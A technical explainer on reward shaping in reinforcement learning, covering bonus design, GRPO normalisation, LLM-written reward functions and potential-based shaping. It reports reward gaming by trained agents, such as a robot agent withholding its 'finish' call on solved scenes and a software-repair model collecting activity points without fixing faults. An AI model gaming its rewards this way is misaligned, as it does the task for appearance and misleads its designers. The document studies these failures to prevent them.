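In another version of the task from the 2026 study of invisible paths, the agent already had a good reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues added one of two novelty bonuses to this reward. E3B gives some reward at every step, depending on how different the observation is from earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD gives a reward only the first time an observation occurs in an episode, and the amount also depends on how novel the observation is over all of training.

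Averaged over five kinds of neural network with memory, the success rate was 48.6% without a bonus. It fell to 38.6% with E3B, which could give a bonus at every step, and was 51.2% with NovelD, which gave one only on first visits.

The two bonuses also differed in size. In the version of the task where only the goal gave a reward, E3B added an average of 0.0207 per step and NovelD 0.0020. Over a full episode of 128 steps, these come to about 2.6 and 0.26 before discounting, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. The first-visit rule may therefore have helped mainly by making the total smaller. The study didn't test a purely lifetime bonus, and it reports only each bonus's average size over training, so it doesn't show how far either one faded.

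### A ladder for failed attempts

Another way to make a bonus fade is to give it only in failed episodes, so that it helps while the agent is still failing and matters less as the agent improves. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bonus to train a robot agent.

The agent is a small language model that can also process images. It controls a robot arm by writing Python code, and after each piece of code it receives text reports and camera images. Each episode allows up to 60 requests (calls to the model). The reinforcement learning took place in simulation, on 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The agent must call a function named "finish" to end an episode properly, because a robot that never signals that its task is complete is of little practical use.

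On the eight hardest tasks, Fan and colleagues added a ladder of subgoals from the ninth round of training onwards. The rungs are events such as grasping an object, lifting it, placing it or opening a joint, such as a drawer. If an episode fails after reaching rung d of a ladder with n rungs, the agent receives

0.15 × d ÷ (n + 1).

On a ladder with three rungs, this gives 0.0375 for the first rung, 0.075 for the second and 0.1125 for the third. The agent can therefore earn at most 0.1125 from the ladder in a failed episode. It receives this reward only once per episode.

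The detector reads the simulator's exact record of the scene, which the agent can't see or edit. A grasp counts only if the object has risen at least 5 cm and the robot's hand is within 13 cm of it. A joint counts once the moving part has covered at least 20% of its initial distance to the target position. The agent keeps the rungs for placing an object, or for moving it towards its destination, only if they still hold when the episode ends. An agent that put a bowl on a plate and then knocked it off would lose that rung, whereas it would keep an ordinary one-time bonus.

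The ladder fits into a fixed order of outcomes:

| Outcome | Reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Scene solved, and the agent calls "finish" | 1 |
| Scene solved, but the agent doesn't call "finish" | 0.25 |
| Failure after reaching a rung, on the eight hard tasks | up to 0.1125 |
| Other failure | 0 |
| Agent runs out of requests, actions or time | −0.1 |
| Agent calls "finish" on an unsolved scene | −0.3 |

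The agent also receives small penalties along the way, for example for failed movements. The paper leaves open whether an episode that reaches a rung and then runs out of requests also gets the −0.1. If it does, such an episode ends with only 0.0125 even if it reached the top rung. This matters because episodes usually fail by running out of requests. In tests of the final model on all 40 tasks, 58 of the 63 episodes that left the scene unsolved ended that way.

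#### What the order of outcomes guarantees

A policy that succeeds more often can have a lower expected return, even though every success earns more than every failure. Suppose, ignoring the other costs and penalties, that route A always reaches the top rung and succeeds 10% of the time, while route B never reaches a rung. Route A's expected return is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1125 = 0.201. Route B's is higher if it succeeds 50% of the time, but lower if it succeeds 15% of the time, which is still more often than route A.

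The ladder can therefore still give the less successful route a higher expected return, but only when the two success rates are fairly close. The ladder also matters less as the agent improves. When the agent succeeds in 90% of episodes, the ladder can add at most 0.011 to its expected return.

Fan and colleagues did not report a test of the ladder on its own. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the share of solved scenes from 55.4% to 73.8% in tests from starting positions held out of training. The eight ladder tasks belong to two of LIBERO's four groups. The "goal" group improved the most of the four, from 25 to 41 solved scenes out of 60, and the long group improved the least, from 15 to 23. Without a training run that leaves out the ladder, it is unclear how much of either gain came from it.

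### Solved scenes that the agent did not declare finished

Late in training, the agent increasingly failed to declare that it had finished. Fan and colleagues tested saved versions of the model on 80 episodes each. After about round 340, the agent still solved around 65% of the scenes, but the share of episodes in which it both solved the scene and called "finish" fell from about 60% to 44%. In the episodes behind this drop, the agent kept taking new images and measurements of a scene it had already solved until it ran out of requests.

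An agent that did this still earned 0.25. This is partial credit for an incomplete success and is separate from the ladder, so making the ladder smaller would not have removed it. It applies to all 40 tasks, and the agent gets it only if the whole scene is solved.

The researchers give three causes:

- A solved scene still earns 0.25 if the agent doesn't call "finish".
- The cost of carrying on after solving the scene has a limit. Each further request costs 0.005 and each further physical action 0.008, up to a total of 0.45.
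- The *critic* gives the agent no credit for stopping. The critic is a set of small neural networks that predict whether the scene will end up solved, and training credits each request with the change in that prediction. Once the scene is solved, the prediction stays near 1 whether the agent stops or measures again.

The rewards strongly favour calling "finish". During training, the program stopped an episode once the scene had stayed solved for 15 requests in a row. If the agent spent those requests only on looking, it lost 0.075 and kept 0.175 of the partial credit. Calling "finish" at once would have earned it 1.

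The penalty for a false "finish" doesn't justify so much checking either. If the agent thinks the scene is solved with probability p, calling "finish" now has an expected return of p − 0.3(1 − p). Never calling it has an expected return of 0.25p − 0.1(1 − p), before subtracting whatever return is lost to further checking. Calling "finish" is therefore better whenever p is above about 21%. An agent that maximised its expected return would not have behaved this way, which makes the third cause especially important. The partial credit reduced the return lost through this mistake, but the critic also did little to help training correct it.

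The same problem had appeared in an earlier run, where the share of solved but undeclared episodes rose to about 20%. Fan and colleagues introduced the penalty for continuing to address this, but it only partly solved the problem. They went back to the version from round 300 for their final model. The version from round 400 did even worse on RoboTwin, a benchmark with unfamiliar tasks and two robot arms, where it called "finish" in no more than 15 of 250 episodes. Fan and colleagues suggest training the decision to stop on a separate target, such as whether the agent has both solved the scene and declared it finished.

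## How a small bonus takes over training, and how to notice

The earlier limits on harm apply to an agent that has found the policy with the highest shaped return. If the only bonus is 0.01, that policy loses at most 0.01 in true return. But training can end with a policy that has a much lower return. Until the agent regularly reaches the goal, a bonus of 0.01 can affect its learning as strongly as a bonus of 1.

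### Before the first success

PPO and related methods make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected, and less likely if it led to a lower one. The difference between the actual and the expected return is called the *advantage*.

Suppose an untrained agent picks up the key in 10% of episodes and reaches the goal in 0.1%. If each update uses 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that none of them reaches the goal. In that case every difference in return comes from the key bonus, so the agent can learn only to pick up the key. Cutting the bonus from 0.2 to 0.01 weakens the learning signal but doesn't change its direction.

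The weaker signal may not slow the agent's learning. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each signal by the typical size of recent ones, so a long run of weak signals changes the network about as much as a long run of strong ones. Q-learning is similar, because an action with an estimated value of 0.01 ranks above one with an estimate of 0, just as an action with an estimate of 1 would.

This is what the designer wants in DoorKey, where the key leads on to the door. It does harm when the bonus and the goal lie in different directions. Suppose the agent starts at a fork, with a useless key on the left and a distant goal on the right. At first it goes each way half the time and reaches the goal in 1% of its attempts on the right, so it succeeds once in 200 episodes. The key bonus teaches it to go left. By the time it goes left in 99% of episodes, it reaches the goal only once in 10,000. The agent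 may never reach the goal at all, and so miss a reward of 1 because of a bonus of 0.01. A flag doesn't help, since the agent already collects the bonus only once per episode.

Even after the first successes, the bonus can have more influence than its size suggests, because the agent learns from differences between episodes. If the agent reaches a goal worth 1 in 1% of episodes, the goal reward has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A bonus of 0.2 earned in half of the episodes has the same standard deviation. When a reward has several parts, training can concentrate on whichever part varies most, which *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists as a common trap.

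### How group normalisation removes the size of the bonus

At this stage a smaller bonus would at least have less influence. One widely used method for training language models can remove that advantage too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, typically 8 to 16 times in Verma's runs. The program scores each attempt and compares it with the rest of its group:

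advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts all fail, and one of them earns a bonus of 0.01. The mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433. The three attempts without the bonus each have an advantage of −0.0025 ÷ 0.00433 = −0.58, and the one with the bonus has an advantage of 0.0075 ÷ 0.00433 = +1.73. If one attempt had reached a goal worth 1 instead, the mean, the standard deviation and the differences from the mean would all be 100 times as large, so the advantages would be the same.

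| Rewards in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, +0.0075 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, +0.0075 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0.01 | +1.73, −0.59, −0.59, −0.56 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.24 |

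Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts. The advantages in the first three rows are then −0.5 and +1.5, but they still don't depend on the size of the bonus. In practice, ε doesn't help either. Verma's sample code sets it to one millionth, so the bonus would have to shrink to about 2.3 millionths to halve the advantages.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) states the general result that, when every attempt in a group fails, the designer's weight on the added reward cancels out if differences in that reward are much larger than ε and any differences in penalties. The paper's agents, which earned an added reward for prediction, collapsed during training into behaviour that was optimal for prediction. Comparison agents with the same penalty and normalisation never collapsed.

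An added reward has no influence on a group in which every attempt earns the same amount of it. Once the agent picks up the key in every attempt, a fixed key bonus raises all rewards equally and cancels out of the advantages. This limits how far the bonus can take over training in tasks where the key is useful. But the next-smallest difference in reward, such as a tiny penalty for an invalid action, is then magnified in the same way.

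#### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

In the third row of the table, all four attempts reach the goal, but one also picks up an unnecessary key on the way. If the reward doesn't fall with the number of steps, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces the detour as strongly as it would reinforce reaching the goal.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a similar case. A model answers a question several times and earns its main reward for agreeing with the majority, plus a small extra reward. When all the answers agree, only the extra reward varies, so dividing by the standard deviation approximately cancels its weight. The unanimous answer may also be wrong. When the answers differ, the weight generally doesn't cancel, because the standard deviation depends on both rewards. In the last row of the table, for example, the bonus changes an advantage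 by only about 0.02.

The influence of the bonus therefore depends on how many groups contain both successes and failures. If attempts are independent, 66% of groups of eight contain no success when the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and the same share contain no failure when it succeeds 95% of the time. In one of Verma's runs, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, and about 70% of training steps had no correct answer. The model learned nothing from these steps because it was rewarded only for correct answers. A small bonus for some intermediate event would have determined everything it learned from them.

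#### Noise grows along with the bonus

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies mistakes. If a detector wrongly reports a subgoal event in one of eight failed attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the bonus. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's estimate of how to change the model. Other things being equal, this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so cutting the standard deviation to a tenth makes the limit 100 times as high.

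*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division. This improved the quality and variety of the model's answers when rewards were detailed but noisy, and made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

#### What changes without the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants by how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO changes which groups it trains on.

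Without the division, a group with a bonus of 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence of a group with a success worth 1. A batch with a few successes will then mostly teach the model to succeed. But if the batch contains no success, the bonus still sets the direction of the update, and Adam may restore much of the update's lost size.

DAPO discards groups in which all attempts have the same reward. If the program checks the task's own reward, it discards the group of four failures along with its bonus. But if it checks the total reward, it keeps the group, because the bonus makes the rewards differ.

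Leaving out the division can also make a small reward too weak. In *GDPO* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With ordinary GRPO, it used the correct format 76.3% of the time. Without the division, this fell to 0%, while accuracy only fell from 30.2% to 29.3%. GDPO normalises each reward separately before combining them, which raised correct formatting to 80.7% and accuracy to 32.8%.

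Separate normalisation is riskier for a subgoal bonus. It gives a rare event the same spread as success even in mixed groups, where ordinary GRPO would keep a small bonus small. Verma tried four versions of the idea with several reward components, and none did better than the existing method. Verma attributes this to correctness no longer counting for more than the other components. This conflict was weaker for the tool-calling model because a well-formed call is part of doing the task properly.

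### Points for activity in software repair

Verma also describes a run in which small rewards kept training going but didn't teach the task. Qwen3-14B was trained to repair about 280 real faults from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in public software projects. For each fault, the model typed commands in an isolated copy of the project, and the project's own tests determined whether the repair worked.

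The first version rewarded the model only for passing the tests. It almost never did, so nearly every group had identical rewards and zero advantages. Within about 30 training steps, the model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about four tokens.

Over the next versions, Verma limited how quickly the model could change. The fourth version also gave partial rewards for activity, such as editing files, running tests and producing a list of code changes. These rewards made attempts in a group differ, which gave the model something to learn from. The sixth version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same problems as before. Verma concludes that the rewards pointed the model towards activity rather than repair.

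The reward figures fit this conclusion. When Verma stopped the run, the mean reward was about 0.181 and the highest about 0.37. Even if the 5% of attempts that passed a test had all earned the highest reward, they would have contributed only 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.019 to the mean. Roughly nine-tenths of the reward therefore went to attempts that passed no test.

But it is less clear that the model kept getting better at collecting the points. The mean reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and fell slightly over the rest of the run, so the model either learned to collect them very early or learned little at all. Verma gives several other possible reasons for the failure, including a model too small for the task, too few problems, and a single reward at the end of about ten turns. The fourth version also changed how training weighted long and short answers, so we can't attribute its greater stability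 to the partial rewards alone.

Verma calls the partial rewards continuous, which suggests that at least some grew with the amount of activity. One-time bonuses would have limited that growth, but they would still have rewarded a first edit to the wrong file and a first test run that fixed nothing.

### Reward functions written by a language model

Wang and colleagues tested good and bad shaping more systematically. For each run, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task, and a new agent then trained on it for 3,000 episodes. In the "one-shot" condition, Haiku wrote the function in a single call; the name doesn't refer to one-time bonuses. In the refined condition, an agent first trained for 500 trial episodes. Haiku then received the results and automatic warnings and revised the function, up to three times.

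The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes of ten runs.

| World | No shaping | One call | Refined | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Shaping helped in the first three worlds, where the agent has to find and use objects in a certain order. It didn't help in FourRooms or LavaGap. FourRooms has no intermediate step that every successful agent must complete, so any shaping must reward something like movement or exploration. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava to the goal, the difference between no shaping and hand-made shaping was tiny compared with the variation between runs, but the functions from a single call did clearly worse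 on average.

The 58.3% for DoorKey is an average over functions that worked very well and functions that hardly worked at all. Ten agents trained on the same function had success rates with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers used ten different functions with the same random seed for training, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Almost all the variation therefore came from differences between the functions Haiku had written, and a designer could have found a bad one by training a single agent on it.

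#### One-time and per-step rewards in the same function

Haiku's reward of 0.02 for each forward step was a per-step bonus, but some of its reward functions combined per-step and one-time bonuses. In the successful DoorKey run that the paper follows from start to finish, the first function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for getting the key and 0.25 for opening the door, with a flag for each. It also gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, holding the key forever would be worth 1, the same as the highest possible reward for reaching the goal.

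The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes with this function. Haiku then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for moving further right than before, and the success rate rose to 67%. This new reward was also limited, since the agent could reach each new column only once. In the next revision, Haiku raised the main bonuses to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploration, and the success rate rose to 78%.

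The final function dropped the exploration rewards, gave 0.3 for the door, and penalised the agent for standing still too long. After full training, the agent reached the goal in 99% of episodes. That run was six times as long as a trial, so the extra training may have contributed as much to the last rise as the final changes did. Haiku also changed several things at once in each revision. The example is consistent with the per-step reward causing the harm, but it doesn't isolate that reward's effect.

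The question can't be answered from the success rates in the table either, because they average over functions with different mixtures of rewards. The paper doesn't include the hand-made functions, so their 100% success rate on DoorKey is evidence for well-tuned shaping in general, not for one-time bonuses specifically.

#### An alarm for reward hacking

After each trial, the program in the refined condition warned Haiku of possible reward hacking if

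mean shaped reward > 0.5 and success rate < 20%.

A second warning, that the added reward might be too weak, appeared if the mean reward and the success rate were both below 0.1.

The first alarm works well for per-step rewards, which can add up to a large total without any success, but it is much worse at detecting problems with one-time bonuses. An agent that always picks up the key for 0.2 and then does nothing useful has a mean reward of 0.2 and a success rate of 0%, which triggers neither alarm. An agent that takes a long detour but always reaches the goal doesn't trigger them either.

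The alarm can also interrupt useful learning. With the one-time bonuses from Haiku's first function, an agent that always gets through the door earns 0.45 before it reaches the goal. If it also reaches the goal quickly in 10% of episodes, its mean reward is about 0.55. The alarm goes off even though the agent only has to learn the last part of the task.

Wang and colleagues found signs of such false alarms when they removed the warning. In new experiments with three runs per condition, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor but only from 93% to 95% on DoorKey.

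The KeyCorridor result is weaker than it looks. The researchers also removed a third warning, for stalled learning, and success fell from 71% to 18%. But that warning requires more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it could not have appeared in 500-episode trials. The 53-point fall must have come from chance differences between runs, which makes a 29-point rise unremarkable.

Another test, however, gives evidence against false alarms as the cause of the failures. Raising the alarm's threshold makes it go off less often, which should have helped if false alarms were the problem. Instead, success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% with a threshold of 0.3 to 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0. These averages come from at most five runs each, with standard deviations of about 40 to 48 points.

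Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs that each condition needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With σ = 40 points and Δ = 29, each condition needs about 30 runs, ten times as many as in the test.

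The evidence for false alarms is much clearer in two simulated walking and running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero. In HalfCheetah the mean reward was around 2,000, and the alarm went off every time. Haiku removed useful parts of its reward function in response. The researchers replaced the alarm with a check for falling or stalling returns, which ended these false warnings but did not reliably improve performance.

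#### Whether the warnings or the advice helped

Besides the warnings, Haiku's instructions for revising a function included fixed advice, such as not to add per-step bonuses. To find out which mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the warnings and then the advice as well, which left Haiku with only the numerical results. On DoorKey, success fell from 97.6% to 87.6% and then to 68.6%. On KeyCorridor, it fell from 86.7% to 70.7% and then to 11.5%, so most of the gain there came from the fixed advice.

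A stricter test gave the model the same advice from the start, along with a full description of the programming interface. This advice recommended one-time milestones over rewards that could accumulate. The researchers compared the first function with the refined one in ten pairs of runs for each of three language models and two worlds:

| Model | World | First function | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
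| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refinement raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

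Simple selection also worked well. Haiku wrote three reward functions independently from its original instructions, and the researchers tried each briefly and trained fully on the best. This gave 92.3% success on DoorKey, compared with 58.3% for a single function. In a further test, Haiku wrote two functions, and the researchers tried each briefly and selected by true success and return. Haiku then wrote two revisions from the numerical results alone, and the researchers trained fully on the best function. This gave 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings, although the differences could be due to chance. A designer who measures true success can therefore reject a bad reward function without diagnosing its flaw.

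### What to log

The most important number is the success rate, which the program should calculate from the task's own reward because the training reward can look good while performance falls. Verma trained a search agent on a reward that gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. The reward stayed around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

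A designer also needs the success rate of a run without bonuses to compare against. In FourRooms, for example, the low success rate with hand-made shaping might look like slow progress on a difficult task. The designer can tell that the added reward lowered the success rate only by comparing it with the run without shaping.

It also helps to log each bonus separately, along with how often the agent earns it. Under Haiku's first function, a total of 0.5 could come from an agent that picks up the key and holds it for 30 steps (0.2 + 0.3), or from one that always opens the door and is beginning to reach the goal. The first agent needs a different reward, while the second probably just needs more training.

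For GRPO, it helps to log how many groups contain only failures and how many contain only successes. Verma recommends tracking the share of groups in which all rewards are equal, because the model learns nothing from them. Once the reward includes bonuses, that share can fall without any increase in success, as it did in the software-repair run. The program should therefore use only the task reward to count all-failure and all-success groups. It can then record how many of these groups have unequal total rewards, since in those the bonuses alone determine what the model learns.

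The third thing to track is when each event happens, including when the agent reaches the goal. These times can reveal a detour that leaves the success rate unchanged. If the agent picks up the key sooner and sooner but takes longer to reach the goal, it is probably giving up progress on the task for an earlier bonus.

Average times can mislead because they leave out episodes in which the event never happens. Suppose an agent at first solves only easy layouts, in 20 steps each, and later also solves an equal number of hard ones in 60 steps each. Its average time to the goal doubles to 40 steps, even though the agent has improved. To avoid mistaking this for a decline, the designer can compare times on a fixed set of layouts and record the share of episodes in which each event happens.

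## Taking the bonus back: potential-based shaping

A one-time bonus distorts the objective because the agent keeps it. If the reward program takes the bonus back later in the episode, the agent gains nothing from a detour. The bonus still arrives at the subgoal event, when the agent can learn from it.

Potential-based shaping works this way. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. Every step from a state s to a next state s′ then earns the extra reward

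F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding F doesn't change which policies are best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of their theorem to work by Porteus in 1975.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

In an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

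Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the path between them.

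The same cancellation applies to loops. Suppose the DoorKey door has a potential of 0.2 while it is open and 0 while it is closed. Opening it gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Closing it on the next step gives −0.2, or −0.198 after discounting. The two rewards sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the door.

### What the theorem rules out

The other half of the theorem, according to Ng and colleagues, is that any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Later papers often shorten this to the claim that potential-based shaping is "necessary", which makes the result sound stronger than it is. For any other form of shaping, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best, though it doesn't have to do so in every environment.

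If γ is below 1, an ordinary one-time bonus is not potential-based. An agent that stands still earns no bonus, so the potential of its state would have to satisfy γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, which requires Φ(s) = 0. This applies both before and after the agent picks up the key, so picking it up would also have to earn 0. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bonus changes the optimal policy in some environment. This happens in the earlier detour example, where a bonus of 0.2 makes the agent take 40 steps instead of 20, though a bonus of 0.1 does no harm.

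A designer usually knows something about the environment, for example that the agent can't walk through walls. Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who knows which steps are impossible, but not how likely the others are or what the task's own reward is. They found that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that can follow the current one. To justify another form of shaping, the designer needs more specific knowledge, such as the lengths of the routes.

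### The flag as a potential

To turn a one-time bonus into potential-based shaping, the designer sets Φ = b × flag. The potential is then 0 before the subgoal event, b after it, and 0 again when the episode ends. This gives three kinds of extra reward:

- When the event happens, the agent receives γb − 0 = γb.
- At every later step, it receives γb − b, so it loses (1 − γ)b.
- At the last step, it receives 0 − b, so it loses b.

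This works like a loan of b. The agent pays interest at a rate of 1 − γ per step and repays b at the end. The table shows the payments for the 40-step detour with b = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

| Moment | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Key picked up at step 10 | +0.198 | +0.179 |
| The 29 steps in between | −0.002 each | −0.045 in total |
| Goal reached at step 40 | −0.2 | −0.134 |

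The discounted total is zero, so the detour is worth its true return of 0.669, and the direct route is again better at 0.818. An ordinary one-time bonus is the same scheme without either deduction (and with b in place of γb), which is why it raised the detour's return to 0.850.

The total is also zero if the key is useless or the detector reports an event that never happened, because the program takes back any bonus it gave. Such mistakes can still slow learning, but they no longer change the best policy.

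A designer who uses a potential may not need a flag. Suppose Φ is 0.2 while the agent is *carrying* the key. Dropping the key then subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward and picking it up again adds 0.198, so the agent can't gain by repeating this. The agent also loses the bonus if it throws the key away, whereas it would keep an ordinary one-time bonus.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

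The cancelling sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the final state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. If both final potentials are zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100, the same as the original rewards.

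The requirement that the final state have zero potential took several attempts to get right, as Grześ shows in the slides for his paper. Ng and colleagues required the extra reward to be zero for actions taken *in* a goal state, which has no effect if the episode stops there. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed making the extra reward zero for the step *into* the goal. But this moves the problem back one step, because the potentials of the states just before the goal can differ in the same way. With the flag potential, it would cancel the final deduction and let the agent keep most of its bonus.

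In the detour example, the final deduction removes most of the bonus's value. Without it, the agent would still lose a little reward at each step after receiving the bonus, but it would keep 0.2 discounted to the end of the episode, or 0.132. The detour would then be worth 0.801, just below the direct route. The smallest bonus that makes the detour better than the direct route would rise only from 0.165 to about 0.225.

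Grześ also shows that without discounting, the final states can all have the same nonzero potential, because every episode then ends with the same leftover amount. With discounting, a shared positive potential would reward the agent for ending the episode sooner.

#### When a time limit ends the episode

Many episodes end because time runs out, which can happen in any state. According to Grześ, the state in which an episode stops counts as final for that episode, so its potential must be zero. The same state keeps its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. An agent that runs out of time after picking up the key therefore loses 0.2 on its last step.

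Grześ assumes that the learning program gives the final state a value of zero, since no more rewards follow. But when a time limit ends an episode, some programs add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned if the episode had continued. With shaping, that estimate already includes the future deduction of 0.2, so setting the potential to zero as well would deduct it twice. In such a program, the cut-off state should keep its normal potential.

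### How rewards that add up to zero can help

An agent that knew all the consequences of picking up the key would ignore the potential, but an agent in training has to learn them. It receives the 0.198 immediately and learns about the deductions from later steps.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates for state s. This holds for Q-learning and similar methods that keep their estimates, called Q-values, in a table. With the flag potential, the agent in effect starts with estimates that are 0.2 higher for every state in which it has the key. Training gradually replaces these starting values with estimates based on experience.

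The equivalence holds for agents that choose by comparing the estimated values of the actions available in a state, such as those that usually take the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, which have no separate entry for each state.

Repayment also helps in the earlier fork example, where even a tiny bonus for a useless key on the left draws the agent away from the goal on the right. With the flag potential, the agent eventually learns that going left earns nothing overall, so the bonus stops drawing it left.

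But the shaping has no effect if the training method uses only each attempt's total reward, as GRPO does in the form described earlier. The flag potential adds zero to every attempt's total, so it doesn't affect the comparison between attempts. Potential-based guidance requires a method that gives separate credit to individual steps.

### Shaping that depends on history

Designers often find it easier to write a reward directly, such as "+1 for moving right or down", than to choose a potential, which assigns a number to every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), tried to convert any such reward into a potential automatically. Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the agent learns it during training as a second set of value estimates, using the designer's reward with its sign reversed.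 Once the agent has learned it, γΦ(next state and action) − Φ(current state and action) equals the designer's reward on average.

This should raise suspicion, because the agent then receives the designer's reward just as if there were no potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method can change the best policy. If a potential depends on the action, the agent must add it back to its estimates when it chooses what to do. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that adding back the *initial* potential was enough, so the agent could skip this step if the initial potential was zero. But the potential changes during training and doesn't stay at zero.

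Nobody had noticed the problem because the original experiments used only good advice. In one, the agent had to cross a 20×20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves to the right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this test and also found that the advice sped up learning. They then derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

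Their alternative, PIES, biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. The guarantee depends on the bias disappearing rather than on a potential, so the designer must decide how quickly to remove the bias.

#### Repaying everything on the last step

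Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simpler way to convert an existing bonus. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode. The program then subtracts all the earlier bonuses, after undoing their discounts:

last extra reward = −(sum of each earlier bonus ÷ γᵏ),

where k is the number of steps since the agent received that bonus. This is *neutralisation*. In the detour example, the key bonus comes 30 steps before the end, so the program subtracts 0.2 ÷ 0.99³⁰ = 0.270. Discounted to the start, this is 0.181, exactly what the bonus was worth.

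The proof requires that the episode ends and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. A bonus may depend on anything the agent has done so far, so a one-time bonus qualifies with or without a visible flag. The paper's main exception is "empowerment", a reward for reaching states where the agent has a lot of influence over what happens next.

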